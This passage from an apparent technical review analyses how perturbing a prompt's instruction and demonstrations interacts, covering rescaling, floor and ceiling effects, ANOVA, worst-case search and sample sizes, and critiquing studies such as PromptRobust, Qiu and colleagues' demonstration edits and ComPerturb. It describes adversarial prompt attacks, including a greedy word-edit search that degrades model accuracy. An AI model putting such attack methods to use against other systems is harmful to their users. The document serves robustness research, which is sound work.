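Some other scale would remove the remaining 8 points too. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revive Geoff Loftus's 1978 warning to psychologists that if an interaction doesn't cross over, some order-preserving change of scale will remove it. In their example, two groups lose the same number of percentage points in a recall test, but one may have lost far more information than the other if recall rises along an S-shaped curve with the information stored. The warning had little effect on practice.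 Of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one journal's 2008 volume, they classed only four as impossible to remove by rescaling.

In the second table, the new demonstrations lower accuracy from 90% to 80% under the clean instruction and raise it from 70% to 78% under the perturbed one. The first change is a fall and the second a rise on any scale that keeps the order of the accuracies, so the two effects can never be equal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same argument about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another.

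Which scale to use depends on the question. Someone who has to correct the model's mistakes cares about how many there are, so all 12 points in the first table matter. Choosing a scale is harder for someone who wants to know whether the model processes the instruction and the examples separately, because nobody knows the scale on which separate processing would look additive. Log-odds is a reasonable candidate, given the hidden-task account, but it may not be the right scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* addresses the same problem for pairs of drugs, and its advice applies well here. It recommends using log-odds by default for outcomes that have an upper and a lower bound, and reporting a second scale if the choice is in doubt.

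Computing log-odds from the accuracy over a whole dataset can also create an apparent interaction where none exists. Suppose that half of the queries start at log-odds of 5 and half at 1, and that each perturbation lowers every query by 1, with no interaction. Average accuracy is then 86% for the clean prompt, 74% after either change and 61% after both. But adding the two effects in log-odds, using these averages, predicts 57% after both. The two changes appear to offset each other by 4 points only because the dataset mixes easy and hard queries.

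Working query by query avoids this problem, but it requires the model's probabilities and not just its answers. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, do this for individual words. They take the log-odds of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, mask different subsets of its words, and combine the results with alternating signs. For two words, the calculation has the same four terms as the formula above, with "present" and "masked" in place of two wordings. When they changed the template and the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the sizeable interactions still reversed or changed markedly in strength. A test that records only right and wrong answers can therefore miss many of these changes.

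### Floors and ceilings

When accuracy is near its limits, an interaction may be poor evidence about the prompt. On a balanced two-label task, guessing is right 50% of the time. Suppose a weak prompt scores 60%, and two perturbations applied separately lower it to 52% and 53%. The additive prediction for both together is 45%, but a model that can no longer do the task will usually score about 50%, which gives an interaction of +5 points. This happens because accuracy can't fall much below chance, not because the perturbations offset each other. Adding the effects in log-odds also predicts 45%, because the floor on that scale is 0% rather than chance.

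A ceiling has the opposite effect. If the clean prompt scores 99% and each perturbed version 98%, both perturbations look harmless, though each may have brought the prompt close to failing on many more queries. Both together might lower accuracy to 93%, an interaction of −4 points. Having so few errors in the first three conditions also makes it hard to measure the effect of either change alone. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a condition that is too easy or too hard to reveal an effect. Their warning is a reason to test prompts on queries where the clean version scores well above chance and well below 100%.

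### More than two factors

Factorial analysis of variance (ANOVA) extends the arithmetic to more versions of each part and to more parts. It calls each thing that the tester varies a factor. For two factors, it writes the accuracy with instruction $i$ and demonstration set $j$ as

$$A_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij},$$

where, much as in Liu and Chu's regression on templates and questions, $\mu$ is the overall average and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the contributions of the two parts. The last term, $c_{ij}$, is the interaction. Squaring and summing each set of terms gives its share of the total variation.

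In the second invented table, the demonstrations' effect is −10 under one instruction and +8 under the other, so their main effect, the average of the two, is −1. This main effect accounts for only 0.5% of the variation, while the interaction accounts for 40%. The demonstrations matter under both instructions, but in opposite directions, so looking only at main effects would make them seem almost irrelevant. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) give the same warning in *Mind the instructions*. In their experiment, which crosses prompt and model choices in 1,536 setups, calibration, an adjustment of the output probabilities, lowered average accuracy for all but the smallest model. But calibration also had eight significant interactions with other choices, so its average effect is a poor guide to its effect in any one setup.

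The main effect also differs from what a one-part test measures. A one-part test changes the instruction but keeps the demonstrations clean, which in the first table would show a loss of 6 points. The main effect is the average of that loss and the 18-point loss with perturbed demonstrations, which is 12 points. Regression software can report either number, depending on how the analyst codes the clean and perturbed versions. The instruction coefficient gives the 6-point loss if they are coded 0 and 1, and the 12-point average if they are coded −½ and +½. People often mistake the effect with clean demonstrations for the main effect.

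A third factor, such as the template, can introduce a three-way interaction. Suppose that the instruction and the demonstrations interact by −12 points when the template uses colons and by −2 when it uses dashes. The three-way interaction is the difference, 10 points. Because the interaction between the instruction and the demonstrations depends on the template, no single number describes it.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors. Eight factors have 28 pairs and 56 triples, and testing all 84 at the usual 5% level would produce about four false positives even if no interaction existed. Weber and colleagues lowered their threshold to 0.00059 to allow for this. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026), which has a small sample, analyzes four factors and their pairs but leaves out triples to keep the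 estimates stable. It treats any effect as a hypothesis until the effect recurs in a larger run and on new models and data.

Testing every combination also takes many prompts. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into slots, each with its own list of candidate texts, and runs every combination. Ten instructions, ten sets of demonstrations and five templates already make 500 prompts. A screening design saves money by running only a chosen few. *TCARD* (2026), for example, describes a search for useful prompt components with 21 runs in total. Without further assumptions, 21 averages can determine at most 21 unknowns, and six components already have 22 (an overall mean, 6 main effects and 15 pairwise interactions). Such a screen can find the components that matter most, but it has to assume that most interactions are negligible.

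### The worst case

A tester may care less about average effects than about how badly a prompt can fail. Let $A(i, d)$ be the accuracy with instruction $i$ and demonstration set $d$, and let $d_0$ be the set that a one-part test holds fixed. Then

$$\min_{i,\,d} A(i, d) \;\le\; \min_{i} A(i, d_0).$$

The inequality holds because the prompts on the right are among those on the left, and adding candidates can't raise a minimum. It doesn't require an interaction between the instruction and the demonstrations. If their effects are perfectly additive, the worst pair consists of the worst instruction and the worst demonstrations, and the one-part test misses the drop in performance from the worst demonstrations. The test gets the right answer only if the fixed demonstrations are as harmful as any in the set.

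In the first invented table, the worst case is 84% when only the instruction is tested and 80% when only the demonstrations are tested. The true worst case is 62%, and it would have been 74% even without the interaction. A worst-case figure from a one-part test can therefore be too high even when the interaction is near zero.

Searching one part and then the other is a natural compromise. It works when their effects are additive, because the worst instruction is then the same whichever demonstrations accompany it. But the search can fail if the two parts interact, as in this third invented table, again in percent.

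| Invented table 3 | Demonstrations 1 | Demonstrations 2 | Demonstrations 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Instruction 2 | 75 | 72 | 70 |
| Instruction 3 | 84 | 50 | 78 |

Starting from the top left, a search over instructions picks instruction 2, at 75%. A search over demonstrations with instruction 2 in place then ends at 70%. Searching the demonstrations first leads to the same cell. Further rounds don't help, because 70% is the lowest figure in both its row and its column. Neither search tests the worst pair, which scores 50%, because instruction 3 does fairly little harm with the demonstrations it was tested with.

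People who search for the best prompt have the same difficulty, except that they are explaining gains rather than losses. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) tunes the instruction first and then the demonstrations, because the model generates the demonstrations under a given instruction. As a check, the study also tries the reverse order and an interleaved search that fits each part to the best version of the other so far. *Prompt Optimization with EASE?* (2024) searches both parts together and reports better results on most tasks. But the paper's earlier experiments used demonstrations with no instruction, so some of the gain may come from having an instruction rather than from searching jointly.

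Noise also lowers the worst measured accuracy, and the effect grows with the number of prompts tested. Suppose every prompt in a 20-by-20 grid has a true accuracy of 80%, and the tester measures each on its own 600 queries. The lowest of 20 measured accuracies will typically be about 77%, and the lowest of all 400 about 75%, though no prompt is worse than any other. Part of any gap between a joint worst case and a one-part worst case therefore comes from testing more prompts. Measuring the apparent worst pair again on fresh queries removes this bias.

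### How many queries does an interaction need?

The standard error of a measured accuracy is roughly how far it tends to fall from the value that unlimited queries would give. For an accuracy near 80% and 600 queries, it is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 600}$, or about 1.63 points. When errors are independent, the squares of their standard errors add. A difference between two conditions combines two accuracies, so its standard error is $1.63 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.3 points. An interaction combines four accuracies, so its standard error is $1.63 \times \sqrt{4}$, or about 3.3 points.

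A 95% confidence interval for the interaction then extends about 6.4 points either way, so a tester usually couldn't distinguish a true interaction of 5 points from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a tester would need about 2,000 queries in each of the four conditions. Detecting a simple difference of 5 points with the same probability would take about 1,000 queries in each of two conditions.

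Those figures assume that the interaction is as large as the effect one would otherwise test for, and it may well be smaller. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, works through the case where the interaction is half the size of a main effect. Its standard error is twice the main effect's, so the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large, and matching the main effect's ratio takes $4^2 = 16$ times the data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the estimates that did reach significance would on average be more than three times too large. The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. It falls to 4 if the interaction is as large as the main effect, and to 1 if it is twice as large.

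In the first invented table, whether the interaction is clearly different from zero depends on the scale. With 600 separate queries per condition, the interaction in accuracy is −12 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is clearly different from zero. In log-odds it is −0.36 with a standard error of 0.22, and the 95% interval, −0.79 to 0.07, includes zero. These data would be enough to conclude that the faults together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, but not to tell whether anything beyond the choice of scale is responsible.

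Reusing the same queries in all four conditions usually helps a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the reason for two models that answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, and when one subtracts the scores question by question, that shared difficulty cancels. The same holds for one model with several prompts. For each query, score every answer as 1 or 0, apply the interaction formula to the four scores, and average the results. If every pair of conditions has the same correlation $\rho$ between scores, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score, the standard errors over $n$ queries become

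$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the simple difference goes from 2.3 points to 1.6 and the interaction from 3.3 to 2.3.

That correlation is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired error of a difference is typically about the same as the error of a single score, as it would be with a correlation of 0.5. Two wordings of one prompt, given to one model, should agree more than two models do. Results from Romanou and colleagues also support this. They divided the variance in correctness into a part due to the question, which cancels in a paired comparison, and a part due to the wording of the prompt, which was at most about half of the total. Their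 figure pools many kinds of perturbation, though, so it may not hold for a particular change of instruction or demonstrations.

Pairing isn't guaranteed to help with an interaction. It would hurt if the clean and doubly perturbed prompts failed on the same queries while prompts that differ in only one part did not. This seems unlikely, since prompts that differ in only one part share the other, and the clean and doubly perturbed prompts share neither.

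If the model can answer the same prompt differently on each run, sampling adds further noise, which can be reduced by averaging several answers per query. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 problems, pairing cut the standard error of a difference from 6 points to 4, and adding averaging cut it to 1 or 2. When the answer is a single word, as in the sample prompt, Miller recommends scoring each query by the probability of the correct answer, which eliminates this noise. Miller advises against reducing the randomness of the sampling instead, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between questions.

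Running ten paraphrases of the instruction on the same 600 queries gives 6,000 answers but only 600 independent queries, and the standard error has to reflect that. On one reading test whose questions come in groups, Miller found that ignoring the grouping made the standard error three times too small. A simple remedy is to resample whole queries, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrased questions. Each resample draws 600 queries at random with replacement, keeps all the answers that belong to each, and recomputes the interaction. The spread of the results over a few thousand resamples estimates the standard error. Repeated-measures ANOVA also accounts for the shared queries, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that with only two conditions it reduces to the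 ordinary paired test.

All of these standard errors reflect only the uncertainty from sampling queries, for one paraphrase and one set of reworded demonstrations. Another paraphrase might interact quite differently with the same demonstrations, and no number of extra queries would reveal that. General claims about paraphrases require a sample of paraphrases, and the same is true for demonstrations, so test budgets have to cover both prompts and queries.

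## What happens when only one part is perturbed?

Most of the evidence on prompt robustness comes from tests that change either the instruction or the examples and hold the other fixed. The results depend on the part held fixed, which differs a great deal from study to study.

### Changing only the instruction

The best-known early test is PromptRobust (2023), in which Zhu and colleagues attacked only the instruction. Half of their prompts were zero-shot. The other half had three demonstrations below the instruction, picked at random from the training data and left unchanged by the attack. They used seven attacks at four levels, on 13 datasets covering eight tasks.

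| Level | What the attack does to the instruction | Average performance drop |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Adds, deletes, repeats or swaps letters (two attacks) | 21% and 17% |
| Word | Replaces words with synonyms or with words that fit the context (two attacks) | 31% and 33% |
| Sentence | Appends a phrase such as "and true is true", or a random string of letters and digits (two attacks) | 11% and 12% |
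| Semantic | Substitutes an instruction written in one of six other languages and translated into English | 22% |

The last column is the performance drop rate, the share of the original score that the attack destroys. For a classification task it is

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A fall from 90% to 60% is a drop rate of 33%, and so is a fall from 60% to 40%. The drop rate can therefore be averaged over tasks with very different clean scores, but it doesn't show how accurate the model was to begin with.

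The drop also varied widely between models. It was 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2. On the film-review dataset SST-2, Vicuna lost 83% of its accuracy, which left it at most 17% accurate, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It must therefore have been giving either the opposite label or no valid label. The second seems more likely, because Long and colleagues traced much of the benefit of a good prompt to valid, well-formatted answers. GPT-4's drop was also 8%, but Zhu and colleagues tested it with instructions that had worked against ChatGPT, because running the search on GPT-4 would have cost too much. Such instructions generally transferred poorly between models, so GPT-4's small drop may reflect either robustness or the use of attacks developed for another model.

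The most relevant result for few-shot prompts is the average drop, which was 33% to 34% without demonstrations and 21% with them. Few-shot prompts did better on nearly every dataset. This fits the hidden-task account, in which demonstrations supply evidence that a damaged instruction no longer does. But the comparison is loose. Zhu and colleagues attacked the three best-performing instructions of each prompt type separately, so the two averages can involve different instructions and different edits. The drop rate also makes prompts with higher clean scores look more robust, since losing 20 points is a 33% drop from 60% but a 25% drop from 80%. Finally, the researchers only included or omitted demonstrations and did not vary their content.

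A drop rate compares a model only with itself. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) compared models with each other in *State of What Art?* and found that paraphrasing an instruction can change their ranking. If one model scores 80% and 74% on two paraphrases and another scores 76% and 78%, the ranking reverses, although neither model loses even a tenth of its accuracy.

PromptRobust's models are now several generations old. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) repeated two of its attacks, one on characters and one on words, on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They mainly studied repairs, but they also measured the damage to unprotected models. They tested six instructions on each of three two-label datasets (grammar, inference and sentiment). All the prompts were zero-shot, so the results cover only instructions without demonstrations.

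The attack is a greedy search:

1. Start from the clean instruction.
2. Make every allowed single edit to it. Discard any candidate that alters a class label or a stop word (a common word such as "the").
3. Measure how far each remaining candidate lowers performance, and keep the most damaging one.
4. Repeat from that candidate until no valid edits remain or the search has used up its budget.

Perturbing only the instruction or only the examples can miss the worst combination of edits, as can searching one part after the other. The performance drops found this way are therefore a lower limit on the largest drop the allowed edits could cause.

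Accuracy fell by an average of 19.2% for Llama 3 and 5.9% for Flan-T5. Word replacements lowered accuracy by 17.4% and character edits by 7.7%. Average clean accuracy was 80.1%, so the overall loss was roughly 10 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues reported an average drop of about 18% for Flan-T5 Large on the same three datasets, about three times the 5.9% above, even though their figure includes the weaker sentence-level attacks. The size of a drop therefore depends heavily on the details of the attack, so neither number can be treated as a property of the model.

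Some of these attacks also barely preserve the instruction's intent. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, "Evaluate the sentiment" becomes "Estimating the emotion", much like the substitution that annotators rejected in PromptSuite. In another, from an inference task, "the given pair of sentences" becomes "the made coupling of condemns". The attack used a synonym for the wrong sense of "sentence", and a human reader would struggle too. Agrawal and colleagues found that performance dropped more when the edited instruction was less similar in meaning to the original. The correlation between drop and similarity was −0.55 for word replacements and −0.70 for character edits. Part of the measured fragility is therefore a reasonable response to a less clear instruction.

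### Changing only the demonstrations

Early work on demonstrations had a similar problem. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that editing the demonstrations alone can substantially change a model's predictions. But Qiu and colleagues point out that studies of this type often steer the model towards an answer the attacker chose, or change an input's meaning but keep its old label. If accuracy then falls, the cause may simply be that the demonstrations were wrong.

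Qiu and colleagues' own edits avoid this ambiguity because the labels stay correct. A task-preserving perturbation replaces a demonstration $(x, y)$ with $(x', g(x'))$, where $g$ assigns each input its correct label. For example, changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" turns a positive demonstration into a negative one. The query doesn't change, so the perturbation is intent-preserving.

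The main experiment used SST-2 with 32 demonstrations. The instruction, "You are doing sentiment analysis. Only output positive or negative," appeared beside every demonstration and the query, and all 33 copies stayed fixed. Qiu and colleagues restricted the output to the two labels, so a model, unlike Vicuna in PromptRobust, could fail only by choosing the wrong label. They edited between a quarter and all of the demonstrations, chosen at random, and averaged the results over 100 draws. As a control, they replaced inputs with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the 15 models.

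| Model | No demonstrations | 32 clean | Half edited | All edited | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
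| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

In their discussion, Qiu and colleagues describe Llama-2-7B as falling from 96.4% to 56.9% and Llama-3.1-8B from 98.2% to 66.0%. Those starting points are the scores with no demonstrations, so the falls show that 32 correct demonstrations can be much worse than none. The effect of the edits is the fall from the clean few-shot prompt, which is slightly larger, at 43.1 points for Llama-2-7B and 32.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

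The zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110, so the test set probably has 110 sentences. With a test set this small, a score near 57% has a standard error of close to 5 points, and redrawing the demonstrations 100 times doesn't reduce it. This error isn't large enough to cast doubt on the largest falls, but it makes differences of a point or two between models meaningless.

The neutral statements usually did much less harm than the edited reviews, even though they removed all sentiment from the inputs. This suggests that the edits did more than obscure the task. One exception is Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse with neutral statements than with edited reviews until every demonstration had changed.

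Losses also grew unevenly as more demonstrations changed. Llama-2-7B lost only 5 points when half of them had changed, about 15 more at three quarters, and another 23 when all had changed. A few unchanged reviews were apparently enough to limit the loss. Larger models did better within most model families, but not always. Llama-2-13B still scored 97.3% with all 32 demonstrations changed, well above Llama-2-70B.

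The accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models barely changed on SST-2, but this could be a ceiling effect, because they score 100% without any demonstrations and may not need them. Qiu and colleagues also used a harder task, the hard split of ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles. They added distracting facts to eight demonstrations and shuffled their premises, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged. With all eight altered, Gemma-4 31B fell from 85.9% to 84.6% and Qwen3.5 27B from 87.1% to 86.6%. Llama-3.1-70B, which had been perfect on SST-2, fell from 75.0% to 69.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its score with no demonstrations. On the easy split, none of these models clearly lost accuracy. The newest large models therefore seem more robust to these edits, and Llama-3.1-70B's perfect score on SST-2 partly reflected an easy test.

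Only Llama-2 models were tested on arithmetic word problems, using 16 demonstrations with irrelevant numbers added. On the complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger models' scores didn't drop. The 70-billion-parameter model did lose about 6 points on the simple problems.

#### Where the edited demonstrations stand

Llama-2-7B was most sensitive to edits near the query. When 28 of the 32 demonstrations were edited, its accuracy was 58.1% if the four clean ones came first and 72.9% if the positions were random. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models depend too much on recent text. But their full results don't support a general rule, because the most harmful position for edits varies by model. With 24 edited demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.1% when the edits came last and 83.4% when they came first. Qwen2.5-3B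 was also usually worst with the edits first.

#### The shift in contextual evidence

Qiu and colleagues explain all this with a version of the hidden-task account. In their version, the hidden variable $h$ includes both the task and assumptions about what the inputs look like and which of their features matter. Thirty-two reviews with added negations are correct evidence about sentiment, but a model may also learn from them to reverse a sentence's surface polarity, in which case it will misjudge an ordinary query. Qiu and colleagues call this a contextual evidence shift.

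To allow for position and model size, they give each demonstration a weight $w_i$, its influence on the answer, with the weights summing to one. The effective share of edited evidence is

$$m = \sum_{i \in \text{edited}} w_i.$$

If one of four demonstrations is an edited one and all have equal weight, $m$ is 0.25. If the edited one comes last and the last position has a weight of 0.55, $m$ is 0.55. Let $R(m)$ be the error rate on clean queries. Removing an edited demonstration with weight $w$, and rescaling the other weights, changes the error by approximately

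$$-\frac{w(1-m)}{1-w}\,R'(m).$$

When error rises with $m$, this is negative, so the prompt improves without the demonstration even though the demonstration was correct.

The derivation is sound but doesn't explain much, because it assumes that a larger share of edited evidence raises the error on clean queries, which is nearly the thing to be explained. Qiu and colleagues also did not measure the weights. They plotted attention for prompts that began with four clean demonstrations and found that larger models attended to those four more than smaller models did. That may help explain robustness when clean and edited demonstrations are mixed. It can't explain the biggest differences in the table, because when every demonstration is edited, $m$ equals 1 whatever the weights are. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-70B then have the same share of edited evidence, but Llama-2-7B scores 56.9% and Llama-3.1-70B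 scores 100%.

The account can be tested, because it predicts that edited demonstrations should help with edited queries. For most models they did. On edited queries, Llama-2-7B scored 48.0% with clean demonstrations and 88.7% with edited ones, and Qwen2.5-32B rose from 37.3% to 99.2%. But edited demonstrations lowered Gemma-4 2B's score from 46.1% to 28.8% and Qwen3.5 2B's from 39.2% to 15.8%. With two labels, a score of 15.8% means that the model was systematically reversing its answers.

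A model that simply copied the label of whichever demonstration looked most like the query would produce much of the same pattern. An edited review shares about 87% of its distinct words with the original but has the opposite label, so such a model would mislabel clean queries after edited demonstrations and edited queries after clean ones. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues found that low proportions of edited reviews did less damage when those reviews looked less like the originals. But copying doesn't explain why two small models got worse on edited queries, either. The behaviour is well documented for SST-2, but its cause is still unclear.

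### Changing one component at a time

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of a prompt in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* Their tool PromptAnatomy splits a prompt into sentences and has a language model assign each to one of five components: role ("You are a response inspector"), directive, additional information, output format, or examples. A second tool, ComPerturb, changes one component while holding the other four fixed. It inserts stray symbols, replaces or deletes a tenth of the words, rewrites a sentence, or deletes the component. They ran it on biomedical questions, translation, password-strength puzzles and code generation, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open-weight models.

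The study measured the attack success rate. The averages below come from an earlier version of it (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025). The control changed no meaningful component.

| Component changed | Success rate, four kinds of edit | Success rate, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 59.7% to 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 54.8% to 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Output format | 52.8% to 54.0% | 54.6% |
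| Examples | 52.7% to 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Role | 51.8% to 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Control | 54.2% to 54.7% | 61.4% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the directive and the additional information are fragile, while the role and the output format are fairly robust. We should be cautious about this conclusion because the control attack, which leaves every meaningful component unchanged, should rarely succeed but does so more than half of the time.

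The likely reason is how they count successful attacks. On the classification tasks, an attack succeeds if the output "no longer contains the correct answer". The formula divides by all samples, although "no longer" might suggest that the model had the answer right at first. Zheng and colleagues don't mention excluding queries that the model already got wrong, and they don't report how many there were. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 queries wrong with the clean prompt, and those 50 plus another 4 wrong after an edit. By this formula the attack has a success rate of 54%, even though the edit spoiled only 4 of the 50 correct answers, or 8%. For translation, an attack succeeds if the output scores below 20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A free but accurate translation of a Latin sentence could easily score below 20 without any attack.

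After subtracting the control, only the directive has a clear average effect. Editing it adds 5 to 7 points, while editing the additional information adds about 1 point and editing the role, the output format or the examples adds nothing. Deleting the directive adds 23 points, and deleting any other component adds less than 1 point.

Even that effect is partly an artefact, because ComPerturb's "directive" combines what this report calls the instruction and the query. In the password puzzles, for instance, the directive ends with the password that the model has to assess. Deleting the directive therefore deletes the question, so the model can't be expected to answer correctly. A stray symbol may land inside the password, which can change the correct answer. ComPerturb's results therefore can't separate the effect of perturbing the instruction from that of perturbing the query.

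Zheng and colleagues also report results after filtering by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. They divide the perplexity of each perturbed prompt by that of its clean version and keep the 20% with the highest ratios. This selects the prompts that have become most unlike normal text, although they present it as a way of ensuring plausible language. Filtering raised the success rate by 5 to 8 points for most edits to the directive and by about the same amount for the control. The gap between edits and the control stayed at 4 to 7 points, and the gap for deletion narrowed from 23 to 18, so the filter produces higher success rates without better evidence about which components are fragile.

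The conclusion that changes of meaning do more harm than changes of form also looks weak. In the unfiltered results for the directive, stray symbols succeeded about as often (60.4%) as synonyms (59.7%) and rewritten sentences (59.9%).

### What one-part tests cannot show

These studies can't show whether instructions or demonstrations are more fragile, because they chose their edits differently. Zhu and colleagues searched for the worst instruction they could find, while Qiu and colleagues edited demonstrations at random according to a fixed procedure. A searched edit will usually look more damaging than a random one, whichever part of the prompt it changes. The studies also used different models and tasks, and changed different amounts of text.

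Each result also holds only for the setting that the tester kept fixed. Llama-2-7B fell to 56.9% under an instruction that named both labels and appeared 33 times. Under a vague instruction, the edited demonstrations might have done more harm because the prompt would have contained less evidence against them, or the drop might have been smaller because the clean score was lower to start with. Similarly, Llama 3's 19.2% loss of accuracy was measured with no demonstrations in the prompt, and we don't know how much five good demonstrations would have reduced that loss or five misleading ones increased it.

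A component that looks unimportant may still matter when others are removed. Deleting the examples had no visible effect in ComPerturb, but the directive, the additional information and the output format remained to specify the task. Deleting one component at a time will make every redundant component look useless, as the demonstrations did beside Long and colleagues' detailed instruction. Zheng and colleagues leave combinations of components to future work.

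The same goes for models that pass. Gemma-4 31B kept 99.9% of its answers right on SST-2 with 32 edited demonstrations and an intact instruction. With accuracy so near its ceiling, the test can't show whether a small fault in the instruction would also have caused errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested one combination by running their attacked instructions on a dataset of adversarially edited queries. Performance was generally worse than with one attack alone, but in some cases it improved. They never changed the examples, so the result is not direct evidence about perturbing the instruction and the examples together, but it is a reason not to assume that the effects of two perturbations add up.

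## What happens when both parts vary at once?

Crossed experiments test the combinations that one-part tests leave out, but most don't cross the wording of the instruction with the content of the demonstrations. Some change only the number of demonstrations or the template around them, and others keep the instruction fixed and change the query. In some experiments, two faults together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, while in others one fault partly cancels the other.

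### Four instructions and many ways to set up the demonstrations

Weber and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment on ANLI, a set of inference questions that annotators wrote so that earlier models would get them wrong. Each question gives a passage and a claim, and the model must decide whether the claim follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and an Alpaca version of each, which had further training on instructions. Each of the eight models answered 600 questions with 192 kinds of prompt, making 1,536 combinations of model and prompt.

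| What varied in the prompt | Settings | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction quality | The two best or the two worst of 15 templates | Largest effect at every model size |
| Instruction version | Two templates of similar accuracy | Differs between models |
| Template around the demonstrations | The query's, or a random one for each demonstration | None, or a slight gain |
| Source of the demonstrations | The same task, or a different one | Large models lose accuracy with a different task |
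| Number of demonstrations | Two or five | Small gain from five, not significant |
| Labels of the demonstrations | Balanced, random, or all the same | Small gain from balance, not significant; large models lose accuracy when all are the same |
| Calibration | Off or on | A loss for all but the smallest models |

Here, an instruction is the text that a template adds to a passage and claim, such as text ending in "Yes, no, or maybe?" The query and each demonstration all have templates. In half of the setups, the demonstrations share the query's template, so a new instruction changes the query and all the demonstrations. In the other half, each demonstration gets a random template, so a new instruction changes only the query.

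The experiment therefore varied the wording of the instruction along with the number, labels and templates of the demonstrations. It did not vary the demonstrations' content in a controlled way, because Weber and colleagues drew new ones for every question, which averaged out any effect of particular examples. The one exception was the change of task, a corruption rather than a rewording, which replaced inference examples with pairs of Quora questions labelled as duplicates or not.

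The large models' accuracy ranged from below chance (33%, with three possible answers) to 67%. Instruction quality, like calibration, had many significant interactions, while the number of demonstrations and the balance of their labels had few or none. Only three of the three-way interactions were significant, all in the two smaller model sizes and involving both calibration and instruction quality. Their coefficients were 3.7, 0.2 and −1.3 points, so ignoring them would make little difference.

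Weber and colleagues conclude that the phrasing of the instruction matters far more than the exact setup of the demonstrations, but their design favoured that conclusion. They tried all 15 templates on the same dataset and kept the two best and the two worst, which more or less guarantees a sizeable effect. They didn't select the demonstrations this way. If they had compared the best and worst of 15 sets of demonstrations, the choice of demonstrations might have looked important too.

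The templates also use different answer words. The two good ones use "true, false, or inconclusive" and "Yes, no, or maybe", while one of the bad ones uses "guaranteed, possible, or impossible". Some of the effect of instruction quality may come from these labels rather than the rest of the wording. In the first trial, one of the two similar templates was among three whose predictions disagreed with those of the other templates, so it isn't surprising that switching between the two changed many answers.

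The more persuasive result is that average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when the demonstrations used random templates, which differed from the query's template in wording and often in answer words. But the models tested, LLaMA and Alpaca, date from early 2023. The crossed experiments discussed below use newer models but vary other parts of the prompt, so they don't show whether this result still holds.

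### Thousands of prompts for each question

Habba and colleagues built DOVE from 7,800 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 78 datasets. For each question, they crossed 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 ways of labelling the options (such as Roman numerals), 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, and either no demonstrations or five. That gives 6,552 versions of each question. The dataset contains about 250 million outputs from five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The demonstrations vary only in number, so DOVE has no data on what happens when their wording changes.

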